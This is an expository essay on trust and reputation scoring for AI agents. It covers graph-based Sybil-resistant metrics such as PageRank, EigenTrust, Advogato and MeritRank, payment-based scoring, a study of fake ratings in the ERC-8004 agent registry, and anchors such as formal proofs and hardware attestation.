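Someone also has to decide which changes to an agent are large enough to restart its record. If every new entry in its memory counted, the agent would never build up a record, but if only a new model counted, an operator could rewrite the agent's instructions and keep the old rating. The agent has to earn trust again after each restart, so an operator might put off a security fix to protect a good record. Letting a new version inherit some trust from its operator's record would reduce that incentive, but it would also let a careless operator rely to some extent on past success.

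## Computing trust from a graph of endorsements

The clinic has never hired agent C, but it can compute a trust score for C from a graph of other parties' endorsements. An attacker can defeat any score that depends only on the graph's shape by copying the graph with false identities, so the methods that resist this attack start from a few agents that somebody already has reason to trust. These methods differ in how far they extend trust from those agents and in how they treat many paths that pass through a single endorser.

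### Following endorsements at random

PageRank, which Google's founders published in 1998, can be pictured as a random walk. Applied to agents, the walk starts at an agent drawn from some starting distribution. At each step it stops with probability 0.15, and otherwise it follows one of the current agent's endorsements, chosen at random. An agent's score is the probability that the walk stops there. Seliuchenko (2026), in *TrustFlow*, a proposal for scoring software agents, writes the condition that the scores must satisfy as

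**r** = α*M*ᵀ**r** + (1 − α)**v**.

Here **r** lists the scores, *M* contains the share of each agent's endorsements that goes to each other agent, α is the chance of continuing (0.85), and **v** is the starting distribution. To find the scores, one puts a guess for **r** into the right-hand side, uses the result as the next guess, and repeats until the scores barely change.

Whether false identities can raise an agent's score depends on **v**. In standard PageRank, a walk is equally likely to start at any agent. Suppose a registry has 60 agents, none of which endorses C, and C's developer adds 40 identities that endorse only C. C endorses nobody, so a walk that reaches C stops there. 40% of walks start at a false identity, and 85% of those go on to C. Another 1% start at C itself, so C's score is 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.01 = 0.35, which is 35 times the average. Levien's *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics*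 (2004) points out this weakness and recommends starting the walks from a small, hand-picked set of nodes. If every walk started at the testing company, C would score zero.

EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed in 2003 for file-sharing networks, builds such a set into the score:

1. Each agent *i* counts its good dealings with agent *j* and subtracts the bad ones. Call the result *s*ᵢⱼ, and treat negative results as zero.
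2. Agent *i* divides each result by its total, so that the trust it gives out adds up to 1: *l*ᵢⱼ = *s*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *s*ᵢₖ.
3. The system repeats **t**_new = (1 − *a*)*L*ᵀ**t** + *a***p** until the scores **t** stop changing. *L* contains the shares from step 2, **p** is spread over the pre-trusted agents, and *a* is the weight they receive.

The division in step 2 prevents an agent from gaining influence by giving more endorsements. It also discards information, so an agent that has had only one good dealing gives all of its trust to the party it dealt with.

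A starting set also limits how much trust a group can gain through a single endorsed agent. Suppose every walk starts at the testing company, which endorses B and one other agent equally, and nobody else endorses B or B's contacts. Then 42.5% of walks reach B. B and the agents reachable only through it share that 42.5%, however many identities they create. Levien calls this the bottleneck property and conjectures that every attack-resistant score has it.

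### Rationing membership at Advogato

Levien used a different method at Advogato, a website for free-software developers that opened in November 1999. Members certified one another, and only accepted members could post articles and comments.

When each candidate is judged separately, an attacker who takes over enough endorsers' accounts to get one false identity accepted can add a thousand more without taking over another account. The registry that accepted anyone with three endorsements has the same weakness. Levien argues that no score that judges candidates separately can avoid it if extra endorsements never count against anyone.

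Advogato therefore decides on everybody at once:

1. Each account receives a capacity, which is large near a hard-wired set of trusted "seed" accounts and smaller further away.
2. An account needs one unit of its capacity to be accepted itself and can pass the rest to the accounts it certifies.
3. The site calculates the maximum flow, the most that can run from the seeds to all the accounts together without exceeding any capacity. It accepts the accounts that receive their unit.

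An account with a capacity of 3 can therefore bring in at most two others, even if it certifies a thousand. If attackers fool ten such accounts, they gain at most 20 places. Honest members compete for the same capacity, so a new certificate can displace a member the site had already accepted, although it never reduces the total number accepted.

After about 18 months, the site had more than 1,000 active members and very little spam or trolling, which Levien presents as anecdotal evidence. Attackers also have much less to gain from a discussion site than from a market that handles money.

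### Adding up paths or measuring flow

Maximum flow can also score a single agent. The weight on each endorsement becomes a capacity, and the score is the most that can flow from the anchor to the agent. A common alternative calculates a score for every path and combines them. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *NostrAgent*, use this approach in an identity system for AI agents. Their formula is

trust = 1 − Π (1 − *d*^length × product of the weights on the path),

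where Π multiplies over all the paths and *d* is 0.5 by default, so each link halves a path's contribution.

Suppose an anchor trusts B at 0.9 and B endorses a target at 1. The single path has two links, so the target scores 0.5² × 0.9 = 0.225. B now creates ten identities, endorses each of them at 1, and has each endorse the target at 1. Every new path has three links and contributes 0.5³ × 0.9 = 0.1125. The score becomes

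1 − 0.775 × 0.8875¹⁰ = 0.765.

| False identities | Score from combining paths | Maximum flow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.225 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.458 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.765 | 0.9 |
| 40 | 0.993 | 0.9 |

With three false identities, the target already scores higher than B, which gets 0.45. Maximum flow gives the target a higher score before any false identities are added, because it does not discount for path length, but adding them does not raise that score. All trust that reaches the target must cross the anchor's link to B, which carries at most 0.9.

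The path formula wrongly treats the eleven paths as independent evidence, when all of them depend on the anchor's opinion of B. Counting that link only once would keep the score at or below 0.45. Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge the bias and calculate that it is at most 1/16 for a pair of two-link paths that share a link. The bias is small for one pair, but an attacker can add any number of paths.

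The proposed remedy is to charge for each identity. In tests, a ring of 20 false identities reached a score of 0.998, and five identities reached 0.48. At 1,000 satoshis per identity (a satoshi is a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin), the 20 would cost 20,000 satoshis, but the five would cost only 5,000, or 0.00005 bitcoin. The charge would therefore give very little protection to a customer who accepts any agent scoring above 0.4.

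Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) point out in *MeritRank* that maximum flow can give the same score to each of many false identities. In the example, B could create a hundred targets, and each would score 0.9. This does not matter much to a clinic hiring one agent. But if a market shared its work among all agents scoring above 0.5, B could take almost all of it, so the market would need a joint limit like Advogato's.

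Two draft standards deal mainly with how agents record the graph. ERC-8107, a proposal for the Ethereum blockchain, lets agents publish graded trust in one another and look for a chain of endorsements that leads to a stranger. If one chain is enough, one agent that vouches too easily can undo the protection, as it can under DeFigueiredo and colleagues' rule. Levien ranks this kind of score as the weakest. The TrustChain draft has both parties sign the record of each transaction. This prevents C from faking a record of a job for an honest customer, but two identities controlled by C's developer can still sign records of fake jobs for each other.

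### Random routes and decaying trust

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008) uses the links between accounts to decide which strangers are real. A link means that two people know each other and trust each other not to create false identities. An attacker can create any number of accounts, but has to deceive a real person to link one of them to an honest account. The paper calls such a link an attack edge.

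1. Each account draws up a fixed random table that pairs every incoming link with an outgoing one.
2. Each account sends a route along each of its links. The route follows the tables for *w* steps, and the accounts along the way register who sent it.
3. An account accepts a stranger if the stranger's routes cross most of its own.

Because the tables are fixed, two routes that cross the same link in the same direction stay together from then on. Routes can also be traced backwards, so at most *w* different routes can come through one link, one for each number of steps already taken. The false accounts' routes must enter the honest part of the network through the attack edges. With *g* attack edges, an honest account accepts at most *g* × *w* false accounts, however many exist. Honest accounts' routes usually cross, for the same reason that two people in a fairly small group often share a birthday.

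Yu and colleagues simulated an artificial network of a million people, in which the routes needed about 1,900 steps. With 2,500 attack edges, which would take about 100 attackers with 25 honest friends each, honest accounts still accepted each other 99.8% of the time. But the limit on false accounts with that many attack edges is 2,500 × 1,900, or nearly 4.8 million, almost five times the number of honest people. Keeping the limit below a million would require no more than about 525 attack edges. SybilLimit, a later version by members of the same team, reduced the limit on false accounts per attack edge from *w* to roughly the logarithm of the number of accounts.

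Nasrulin and colleagues limit what an attacker can gain from false accounts rather than trying to identify them. Their method, MeritRank, modifies existing scores with several kinds of decay.

*Transitivity decay* ends a random walk with probability α at each step (in PageRank, α was the chance of continuing). Suppose an agent's score is the share of walks that visit it, and an attacker with score *h* arranges its false identities in a line behind it. If walks never stopped, every false identity would also score *h*. With α = 0.4, they score 0.6*h*, 0.36*h* and so on, and their total never exceeds 1.5*h*, however long the line is. With PageRank's stopping probability of 0.15, the total could reach 5.7*h*.

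*Connectivity decay* penalises an agent whose support depends on one intermediary. An agent's score falls from *R* to (1 − β)*R* if the share of walks to it that pass through a single other agent exceeds a threshold. False identities typically connect to the honest network through one link, so this rule usually lowers their scores.

*Epoch decay* makes old reputation fade. In the simulations this helped the attacker, even though it sounds sensible for agents whose operators can replace the model. The attacker could create new identities every week and benefit from the greater weight on recent feedback.

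The simulations used nearly three years of posts, likes and votes from the 2,057-user forum of MakerDAO, an organisation that runs a cryptocurrency. The attacker was always one of the ten most reputable members. Transitivity decay and connectivity decay together limited the attacker's gain, even as the attacker added false accounts. These accounts were simulated, so the results show how the scores respond to known attacks but not what a real attacker would try next.

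### How many links an attacker can get

Graph defences depend on the assumption that attackers gain few links to honest nodes. SybilGuard and its successors also assume that the honest part of the network is well connected throughout, so that a short random walk from any honest node could end up almost anywhere in it. Alvisi, Clement and colleagues review the evidence in *Communities, Random Walks, and Social Sybil Defense* and conclude that neither assumption seems to hold in real social networks.

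Earlier experiments with fake profiles found that people accepted strangers as friends far more readily than the defences had assumed. To see how much this mattered, Alvisi and colleagues attached simulated false accounts to real networks, including one from Facebook. SybilLimit worked very well when the number of attack edges was about 1% of the number of links between honest accounts, within its theoretical limit. As the number rose above that, honest accounts made up a rapidly shrinking share of the accounts it trusted most.

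Real networks also consist of tightly knit communities with few links between them. Viswanath and colleagues observed in 2010 that these defences in effect pick out the community around the account doing the checking. Honest people in other communities can therefore look just like false accounts, and an attacker who knows where the communities are can exploit this. Attacks on RenRen, a Chinese social network, did not have the structure that the defences rely on, and Alvisi and colleagues found that the leading methods could not stop some very crude attacks.

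Random walks are still useful despite this criticism. Alvisi and colleagues compared four properties of a network that a defence might monitor. An attacker could copy the usual distribution of friends per account with no attack edges, and could preserve the network's small diameter with one. Far more were needed to preserve conductance, which measures how many links connect each group to the rest of the network and governs how fast random walks spread. They therefore recommend a smaller goal. After simple checks catch the crude attacks, each honest user would rank nearby accounts with a personal version of PageRank and trust as many from the top as needed.

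Links may be even easier to get in a market of AI agents than in a social network, where making a friend takes time. An agent that automatically endorses anyone who completes a job for it will provide an attack edge after one honest job.

### Payments as endorsements

If endorsements cost nothing to give, a score can rely on payments instead. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, collected records of 66 million payments made through x402, which AI agents use to pay for online services. Over 157 days, from March to August 2026, 162,882 buyers paid 50,390 providers a total of $6.1 million, with a median payment of one cent.

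Anduin scores a provider from one buyer's point of view. Each path runs from the buyer to a provider it already pays, then to another customer of that provider, and then to a candidate that the other customer has also paid. Suppose the clinic has paid a translation service $4. Customer X has paid the service and agent C $8 each, and customer Y has paid them $1 each. Ramji and colleagues propose three scores:

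- *Maximum flow* gives C a score of 4, because everything has to pass through the clinic's own $4.
- The *summed* score gives each customer a separate allowance of $4. X contributes 4 and Y contributes 1, for a total of 5.
- The *amplified* score pools the two allowances into $8 and lets X use whatever Y leaves over, which gives C a score of 8.

An attacker can move money between its own identities and pay only the transaction fees. But to create a path from the clinic, one of its identities has to pay a provider that the clinic already uses. Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker who spends *m* dollars in this way can't raise its score above *m* under any of the three rules, however many identities it has.

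They tested the scores on 813 buyers who later paid a provider new to them. The table shows how often each score had ranked that provider first and the minimum an attacker would have to spend to reach a given position in all 813 buyers' rankings.

| Score | Ranked the buyer's next choice first | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of paying customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
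| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summed | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Collaborative filtering counts how many customers of the buyer's own providers have also paid the candidate. It predicts about as well as the amplified score, but an attacker can beat it for $358. Beating the amplified score costs about 23 times as much, or 20% of the 813 buyers' total spending. Maximum flow predicted badly because it gave several providers the same score for 78% of the buyers.

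The 20% figure applies only to an attacker who wants to rank first for every buyer. Ranking in the top 25 costs 1.3% of the buyers' spending, or about 68 cents per buyer, and may be enough if buyers choose from a list. Ranking first for only the largest buyer, who had spent $12,612, costs $291.

The proof also assumes that the attacker does not own any provider the buyer already uses. An attacker could break this assumption by selling the clinic something cheap and useful. The attacker's identities could then pay that provider, and the money would return to the attacker. The accuracy figures measure whether a score predicts what buyers choose next, so a score that recommended a bad provider would count as accurate if many buyers chose it.

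### Reputation carried from one skill to another

An agent's good record may come from a different kind of work. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, examine scores that are specific to a skill but borrow evidence from related skills when direct evidence is scarce. Their estimate of an agent's competence at skill *k* is

Σ *W* × *n* × *o* / Σ *W* × *n*,

summed over all skills, where *n* is the number of tasks the agent has done in a skill and *o* is its average result. The weight *W* is 1 for skill *k* itself and a smaller number, β, for related skills.

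In simulations, borrowing helped most when agents differed widely, the skills were correlated and there was little direct evidence about each agent. With one task per skill, it reduced the loss from choosing the wrong agent by 40%. The gain on real data was smaller. Fourteen agents had attempted 168 tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps, and the best agent for phone tasks was not the best for payments or music. Choosing the best agent for each app instead of the best overall raised the average score from 0.743 to 0.784. On a harder set of tasks, the gain was only 0.01.

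Borrowing also lets an attacker carry reputation from an easy skill to a hard one. Suppose an agent has done *B* note-taking tasks perfectly and has never attempted a phone task. Its estimated score for phone tasks is (β*B* × 1) / (β*B*) = 1. Because β and *B* cancel out, one successful note-taking task is enough for a perfect score, and limiting the number of note-taking tasks or reducing β would not help. In Xia and Wang's test, the system then sent phone tasks to this useless agent, and the loss rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1.

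The paper's solution is to borrow no evidence from other skills when an agent has no direct evidence in the skill being scored, which brought the loss back to zero. The paper acknowledges that an attacker can still get past this rule with some work. Under its formula with β = 0.1, an agent that fails one phone task and completes 100 note-taking tasks would score 10/11, or 0.91.

The problem arises because the formula reports an average without accounting for how little evidence supports it. Subjective logic, which keeps uncertainty separate, would count the single borrowed task as a tenth of a success and put the probability at 0.52, barely above the base rate of 0.5. A long record of easy tasks could still raise that figure, but limits on *B* and β would then have some effect.

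A trust graph can also track reputation in different skills separately. In TrustFlow, each agent has a list of scores instead of a single score, and an endorsement passes on reputation mainly in the subject of the job that led to it. Seliuchenko reports that attacks reduced the accuracy of TrustFlow's recommendations by at most four percentage points, but the test involved only 50 agents, two of them malicious.

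### What resistance costs honest newcomers

As in Seuken and Parkes's proof, a score based only on the graph must be the same for an honest newcomer and a false identity if they have the same position in it, so using the score to keep out the false identity also keeps out the newcomer.

The decay in MeritRank can also lower the scores of honest agents. When walks stop with probability 0.15 at each step, up to 52% of them can reach an agent four links from the start. At 0.4, at most 13% can. Connectivity decay changed the scores less overall, but it penalises agents with a single endorser, even honest ones. With β = 0.5, an honest newcomer with one endorser loses half its score until another agent vouches for it.

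SybilLimit and similar methods exclude newcomers before calculating trust. They repeatedly remove every account with fewer than five links so that the network is well connected enough for the calculation. Alvisi and colleagues found that this step removed over 85% of the accounts in a network of Wikipedia editors and about a third of those in the Facebook network.

Anduin can rate a provider for a buyer only if another customer has paid both that provider and one the buyer has paid, and the tests left out every provider with fewer than two customers. A longer payment history helps somewhat. The provider that a buyer chose next was among the candidates 70.5% of the time with 15 days of payments and 90.7% of the time with 90 days. A buyer that has made no payments gets no ratings, and Ramji and colleagues suggest that it start from a list of approved providers.

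An agent can't earn a rating until somebody takes a chance on it. Levien proposed a way to share this work in a system for recommending songs: some listeners would seek out songs whose high ratings rested on little evidence, then add their own opinions. The clinic could similarly give unrated agents a few small claims. But if five honest newcomers and C's forty false identities were waiting for a trial and the clinic picked one at random, it would pick a false identity eight times out of nine. If the clinic instead offered one trial to each verified principal, the five newcomers would get five of the six trials.

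## What the ERC-8004 agent registry recorded in 2026

Since January 2026, anyone has been able to list an AI agent in a public registry on the Ethereum blockchain and rate almost anyone else's. The registry follows ERC-8004, a proposed standard meant to help agents find and assess agents they don't know. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep identical copies of, so no single company controls it and nobody can delete an entry. Programs stored on the blockchain, called smart contracts, determine which entries the registry accepts. Users pay a small fee for each entry they add, using accounts called wallets, which are free to create.

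If agent C were listed in the registry, the clinic's assistant could read C's ratings without asking C's developer for anything. The value of those ratings would depend on who could write them.

### Three registries and one rule

The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file, stored elsewhere, that describes the agent and how to reach it. Anyone can register an agent and add the file later. Only the owner, or someone the owner has authorised, can change the link. The owner can transfer the agent's number to someone else, and the ratings go with it.

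The reputation registry holds the ratings. Each consists of a number, up to two tags naming what the number measures, and an optional link to evidence such as proof of payment. A wallet can rate any agent any number of times, but the contract rejects ratings from the agent's owner and authorised operators. Reviewers can mark their ratings as withdrawn, and anyone can post a reply.

The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. In one draft of Ethereum's *ERC 8004* standard, the agent's owner requests a check and names the validator. Only that validator can respond, with a score from 0 to 100. The validator might repeat the job or verify a cryptographic proof of how the agent did it. Because the owner chooses the validator, the owner can shop around for a lenient one, as developers can with graders.

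C's developer can get around the ban on rating one's own agent by opening a second wallet. An earlier version of the standard, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), also required an agent to authorise each customer before that customer could rate it. This would have stopped strangers from posting bad ratings, but C could still have authorised forty of its developer's own wallets and refused a customer who seemed likely to complain. The contracts now in use do not have this requirement.

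### Mostly empty registrations

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong and colleagues collected every identity and reputation entry on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base blockchains from launch to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
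| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

The total of more than 170,000 agents is therefore a poor guide to how many a customer could hire. On Ethereum, 53% of registrations never linked to a file, and on Base 37% never did. Even the agents in the second row may not work, because the count is of services that owners declared, although the paper's abstract describes them as live. Many of the files are also copies. One trading-agent template accounts for 49,187 agents, almost all of them on BSC.

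Some bulk registration has an innocent explanation. The platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses, presumably those of its users. One wallet can therefore register thousands of agents without running them.

### Four conditions for a usable score

Xiong and colleagues found that the registry met none of the four conditions they set for relying on an agent's average rating. The ratings must be comparable, a few dishonest ones must not be able to move the average far, each must reflect a real interaction, and manipulation must cost more than the manipulator gains.

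Ratings are not comparable because the contract accepts almost any number under any tag. The same field holds marks out of 5, marks out of 100, yes-or-no answers, response times and sums of money. On Base, 730 of the 764 values above 100 were reports of revenue. Comparing only ratings with the same tag does not solve the problem. Ratings tagged "review" on Ethereum had a median of 4, but a quarter of them were 86 or higher, apparently because some reviewers marked out of 5 and others out of 100. If one customer gave C five out of five and another gave it 95 out of 100, C's average would be 50. Average ratings also barely agreed across blockchains, with a rank correlation of 0.05 for 159 agents rated on both BSC and Base.

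The average is also easy to move, because a single rating can be as high as 10³⁸ or as low as −10³⁸. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero.

A cap on ratings would prevent this attack, but an attacker could still post a series of top marks. If an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, and the highest permitted rating is *v*_max, the number of top ratings needed to reach a threshold τ is

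*k* = *n*(τ − *m*) / (*v*_max − τ), rounded up.

Suppose C has 4 ratings that average 80 out of 100, and customers hire only agents that average at least 90. C's developer needs 4 × (90 − 80) / (100 − 90) = 4 ratings of 100 to raise the average to 90. If C had 400 ratings with the same average, the developer would need 400 more ratings of 100.

Most agents in the registry have so few ratings that they need very few top ratings to reach 90 on a scale of 0 to 100. Among ratings that seemed to use that scale, the median agent on each blockchain needed one top rating, and 68% to 88% of agents, depending on the blockchain, needed five or fewer.

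Damaging a rival can be even easier than promoting oneself. If a rival has four ratings with a mean of 95, a single zero lowers the mean to 76. The rival then needs seven ratings of 100 to raise it to 90.

The third condition fails because a reviewer does not have to show that it ever hired the agent. Proof of payment and a link to a task were both missing from 98.7% of ratings on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base, and 100% on BSC. Xiong and colleagues also checked whether reviewers on Base might have paid without mentioning it. They looked for the type of transfer that x402 payments use, to any recipient, and found that 93.8% of the reviewers had made none during the study. Some may have paid in another way or used a free service. But 11,800 of the rated agents on Base had no registration file, so customers probably could not have learned from the registry what those agents did.

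Manipulation is also cheap. The median fee for posting a rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base. Since the median agent needs only one top rating to pass 90, these are also the median costs of pushing an agent past that score. Forty ratings for C on Base would cost its developer about 11 cents, plus the fees for sending money to the wallets. The 400 ratings in the larger example would cost $1.08.

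The median agent on Base with any traceable payments had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a rating. This is a rough measure of what an attacker could gain, because it counts everything an agent had earned, not the extra business a better score would bring. The study did not test whether scores affect customers' choices, but an attack that costs a quarter of a cent would pay for itself if it brought in one customer who spent a cent.

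### Tracing reviewers to their funders

A new wallet usually can't post a rating until somebody sends it money for the fee, and the blockchain records the sender. Xiong and colleagues used this to look for Sybil identities:

1. Find the first address that sent money to each reviewer's wallet, ignoring smart contracts.
2. Group the reviewers that share a first funder. If one reviewer funded another, trace the chain back to its start.
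3. Merge groups across the three blockchains when the same address appears in more than one.
4. Flag the grouped reviewers, remove their ratings and recalculate each agent's average.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with a flagged rating | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents left with no valid feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

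Removing the flagged ratings on BSC and Base mostly left agents without a score. On Ethereum, it affected fewer agents, but they included many of the agents customers would be most likely to hire. Flagged ratings appeared on 81% of the rated agents with a valid file and a declared service. When these agents also had other ratings, the flagged ones typically raised their averages by about 16 points.

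Some groups of wallets are very hard to explain as innocent. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 did nothing afterwards. The funding rule alone would not have linked these wallets, because it ignores contracts. The researchers found the operator by examining the transactions behind the contract.

### What shared funding cannot prove

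Two wallets with the same funder may belong to different parties. If a platform signed up 200 real customers and sent each one a few cents to cover fees, all 200 would have the same first funder, and the method would flag them all. Cryptocurrency exchanges could cause the same mistake on a larger scale, because customers withdrawing from one exchange may all receive money from the same address. The study excludes contracts as funders but describes no step for excluding exchanges.

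On BSC, where an agent had both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones lowered its average by a median of 9.1 points. This also raises doubts about some of the flagged groups, since developers who were mainly praising their own agents would normally raise the average. The low ratings could come from attacks on rivals, or from an automated testing service that uses several wallets.

On BSC, 20 wallets with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, or 74% of the total. They gave a score of 70 nearly three quarters of the time. Even if a testing company runs these wallets openly, without deceiving anyone, counting them as 20 independent reviewers would be a mistake.

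Payment records also do not show whether the reviewers were real customers. On Base, 669 ratings cited the unique code of a real x402 payment, and at least 600 of these ratings came from flagged reviewers. Nearly all of the payments went into an account that one marketplace uses to hold money for every job, so the researchers could not tell which agent each payment was for. The reviewers may have been real customers whose wallets the marketplace had funded, or one party paying itself, or they may have copied the codes from the public record.

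The method can also miss false identities, because a careful developer could fund each wallet from a different source. The true share of Sybil reviewers could therefore be lower or higher than the table's figure. The finding that the ratings lack evidence is more secure, because it doesn't depend on who funded whom. Even if forty separate parties had rated C, the clinic usually couldn't tell whether any of them had hired C.

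### The designers' defence

The designers never recommended the plain average as a measure of trust. The ERC-8004 draft warns that results are open to Sybil attacks unless the user filters them by reviewer, and the averaging function in the current contracts requires a list of reviewers to include. The designers aimed to publish ratings in a common format, and they expected outside companies to assess reviewers and calculate better scores.

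Used as intended, the registry would give the clinic something like the personal starting point that protects scores on a trust graph. The clinic would list the reviewers it trusts, and the forty wallets that C's developer controls would have no effect. This would work only if the clinic already knew reviewers who had rated the agents it was considering. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a forum analysis of about 34,000 agents, found that 95% had no recorded client.

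Quicknode, an outside company that provides access to blockchains, scores each agent from 0 to 100 in its *ERC-8004 Explorer*, with separate parts for feedback, validation, Sybil resistance and reliability. The feedback part counts only approved tags and discards values outside 0 to 100. Discarding these values is better than capping them, because a cap would turn a report of $1,600 in revenue into a perfect score.

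Quicknode also publishes its formula, so the clinic can recalculate a score from the public record without trusting the company's arithmetic. But a correctly calculated score will still be misleading if the reviewers invented their ratings.

Xiong and colleagues want more of the protection built into the standard. They recommend:

- one agreed test of whether an agent is live, with inactive agents hidden from searches;
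- a fixed unit and range for each tag;
- a median or trimmed average, with a limit on each reviewer's influence;
- a link from each rating to a payment or verified task, or at least a label showing which ratings have one;
- a cost for rating that rises with its influence;
- a limit on the combined influence of reviewers with the same funder or verified identity, and a ban on ratings from the group that includes the agent's owner.

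The limit on each reviewer would prevent repeated ratings like those from one wallet on Base, which rated the same agent 1,181 times. A median would stop a single extreme rating from ruining a score, but it would do little to protect an agent with few ratings. If an agent has four honest ratings, five false ones are enough to control the median.

Requiring payments would add little to the cost of false ratings if developers could pay their own wallets. Anduin limits this problem by starting from the buyer's own payments. Grouping reviewers by funder would encourage attackers to use separate funders and might force honest customers of one exchange to share a single vote. Xiong and colleagues did not build or test any of these changes, so the effects on attackers and honest newcomers are unknown.

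### Changes since May

The number of registrations has grown quickly. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) puts the number of agent identities in blockchain markets at more than 550,000 by October 2026. In the same month, a live dashboard from ASPERN, a company that tracks money managed by agents, showed 941,317 ERC-8004 registrations, of which 22% had a readable description. The two totals probably cover different sets of blockchains, and neither measures whether the ratings have improved. *AgentValve* still used the figures from May to argue for limits on payments to strangers.

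The validation registry could provide some of the missing evidence, but it does not appear to have gone live on the main networks by the summer. Xiong and colleagues found no deployment by 13 May on the three blockchains they studied. In April, Quicknode (2026) listed addresses for a third contract, apparently the validation registry, on several test networks. The standard's maintainers added another blockchain, 0G, to their official list in June, but 0G Labs (2026) published addresses only for the identity and reputation registries. According to *erc 8004 contracts*, a copy of the contracts' documentation, the validation part is still under revision.

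Developers are proposing validators that would give opinions instead of repeating the work. On the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, one contributor describes a service that judges whether an agent's planned action is sound, and says their own trading bot has to pass this check before every trade. The service signs each verdict before the outcome is known and publishes both its successes and its failures. At the time of the post, it had six wins and six losses. Twelve outcomes are too few to show whether the service is a good judge, but a longer record of this kind would provide evidence for referral trust that ordinary customer ratings do not.

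Such opinions would appear in the validation registry as scores from 0 to 100, alongside the results of repeated computations. A customer who averaged the scores would be combining different kinds of evidence, as already happens with the ratings. Contributors to the thread therefore want validators to state in each signed verdict whether they repeated the work, verified a proof or gave an opinion.

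## What a chain of trust can be anchored to

A validator's opinion of agent C is useful to the clinic only if the clinic has reason to trust the validator. If that reason is another agent's endorsement, the clinic needs a reason to trust that agent too. The chain can go on forever, return to an agent already in it, or stop at an anchor, which is something the clinic trusts on grounds other than an agent's endorsement. Nobody can follow an endless chain, and agents in a loop only repeat each other's opinions, so a useful chain has to stop at an anchor.

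The clinic's chain is anchored to the hand check of A's verdicts. Other chains are anchored to a calculation, a computer chip, a deposit or an institution. Any of these anchors can fail, and each supports a different claim. For instance, proof that a real company runs C is not evidence that C files claims correctly.

### Results that anyone can check

When the clinic can check C's work itself, it doesn't need to trust C. Tomašev and colleagues call this "trustless" delegation, and give mathematical proofs and formal verification of code as examples.

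Lean is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Its kernel, a fairly small part of the program, rejects a proof if any step breaks the rules of logic. The check is the same whether the proof was written by a famous mathematician or a model with a record of lying. Readers still have to trust the kernel and the proof's starting assumptions, but Lean can list the assumptions, and other people have written separate programs that can check the same proof.

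The author may still have proved the wrong statement. Suppose a developer wants proof that a program sorts insurance claims by date, but the formal statement requires only that the output be in date order. A program that discards every claim and returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has nothing out of order. Lean would accept the proof. The statement should also have required the output to contain exactly the claims that went in, and only someone who knows what the developer wanted can notice the omission. That person can skip the proof, however long, but has to read the statement and every definition it uses.

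Much of C's work has no such test. A program can confirm that a billing code exists and that the total adds up, but it can't check from the claim alone whether the code describes what the doctor did. Reid and colleagues point out that software is unusual because programs can check it automatically and errors show up quickly. Legal work needs a qualified person to assess it, and a long-term plan has no right answer to compare it with.

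### Proof of which code ran

If nobody can check the answer directly, someone can at least check how the agent produced it. The simplest way is to rerun the program on the same input and compare the results, one of the checks the ERC-8004 validation registry is meant to record. This would catch an operator who altered C's output or substituted a cheaper model. The comparison is harder with language models because they usually choose words partly at random, and small differences in arithmetic between machines can change a word even with the randomness turned off. The second run also takes about as much computation as the first.

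Hardware attestation avoids the second run:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key inside a chip.
2. When the operator loads a program, the chip computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes.
3. The customer sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the fingerprint. The operator therefore can't reuse an old reply.
4. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key, and compares the fingerprint with that of the version the testing company examined.

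Replacing C's model would change the fingerprint, so customers would know that C's old record no longer applied. But the fingerprint covers only what is on the chip. If C is a small program that sends every request to another company's model, that company can change its model without changing C's fingerprint. Customers also have to trust the chip. In 2018, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract attestation keys from Intel processors, which would have let an attacker sign false fingerprints.

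Even perfect attestation would not show that C is fit for the job. If the tested version of C invents billing codes, the chip will still correctly confirm that the same version is running.

### Checking a random sample

People who can judge C's work, but have no time to judge all of it, can mark a random sample. Suppose C gets a fraction *p* of its claims wrong. The chance that *n* randomly chosen claims are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

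*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if people check *n* claims and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. With 300 clean checks, the limit is 1%. An agent that files 20,000 claims a year could still get 200 of them wrong. A single failure among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

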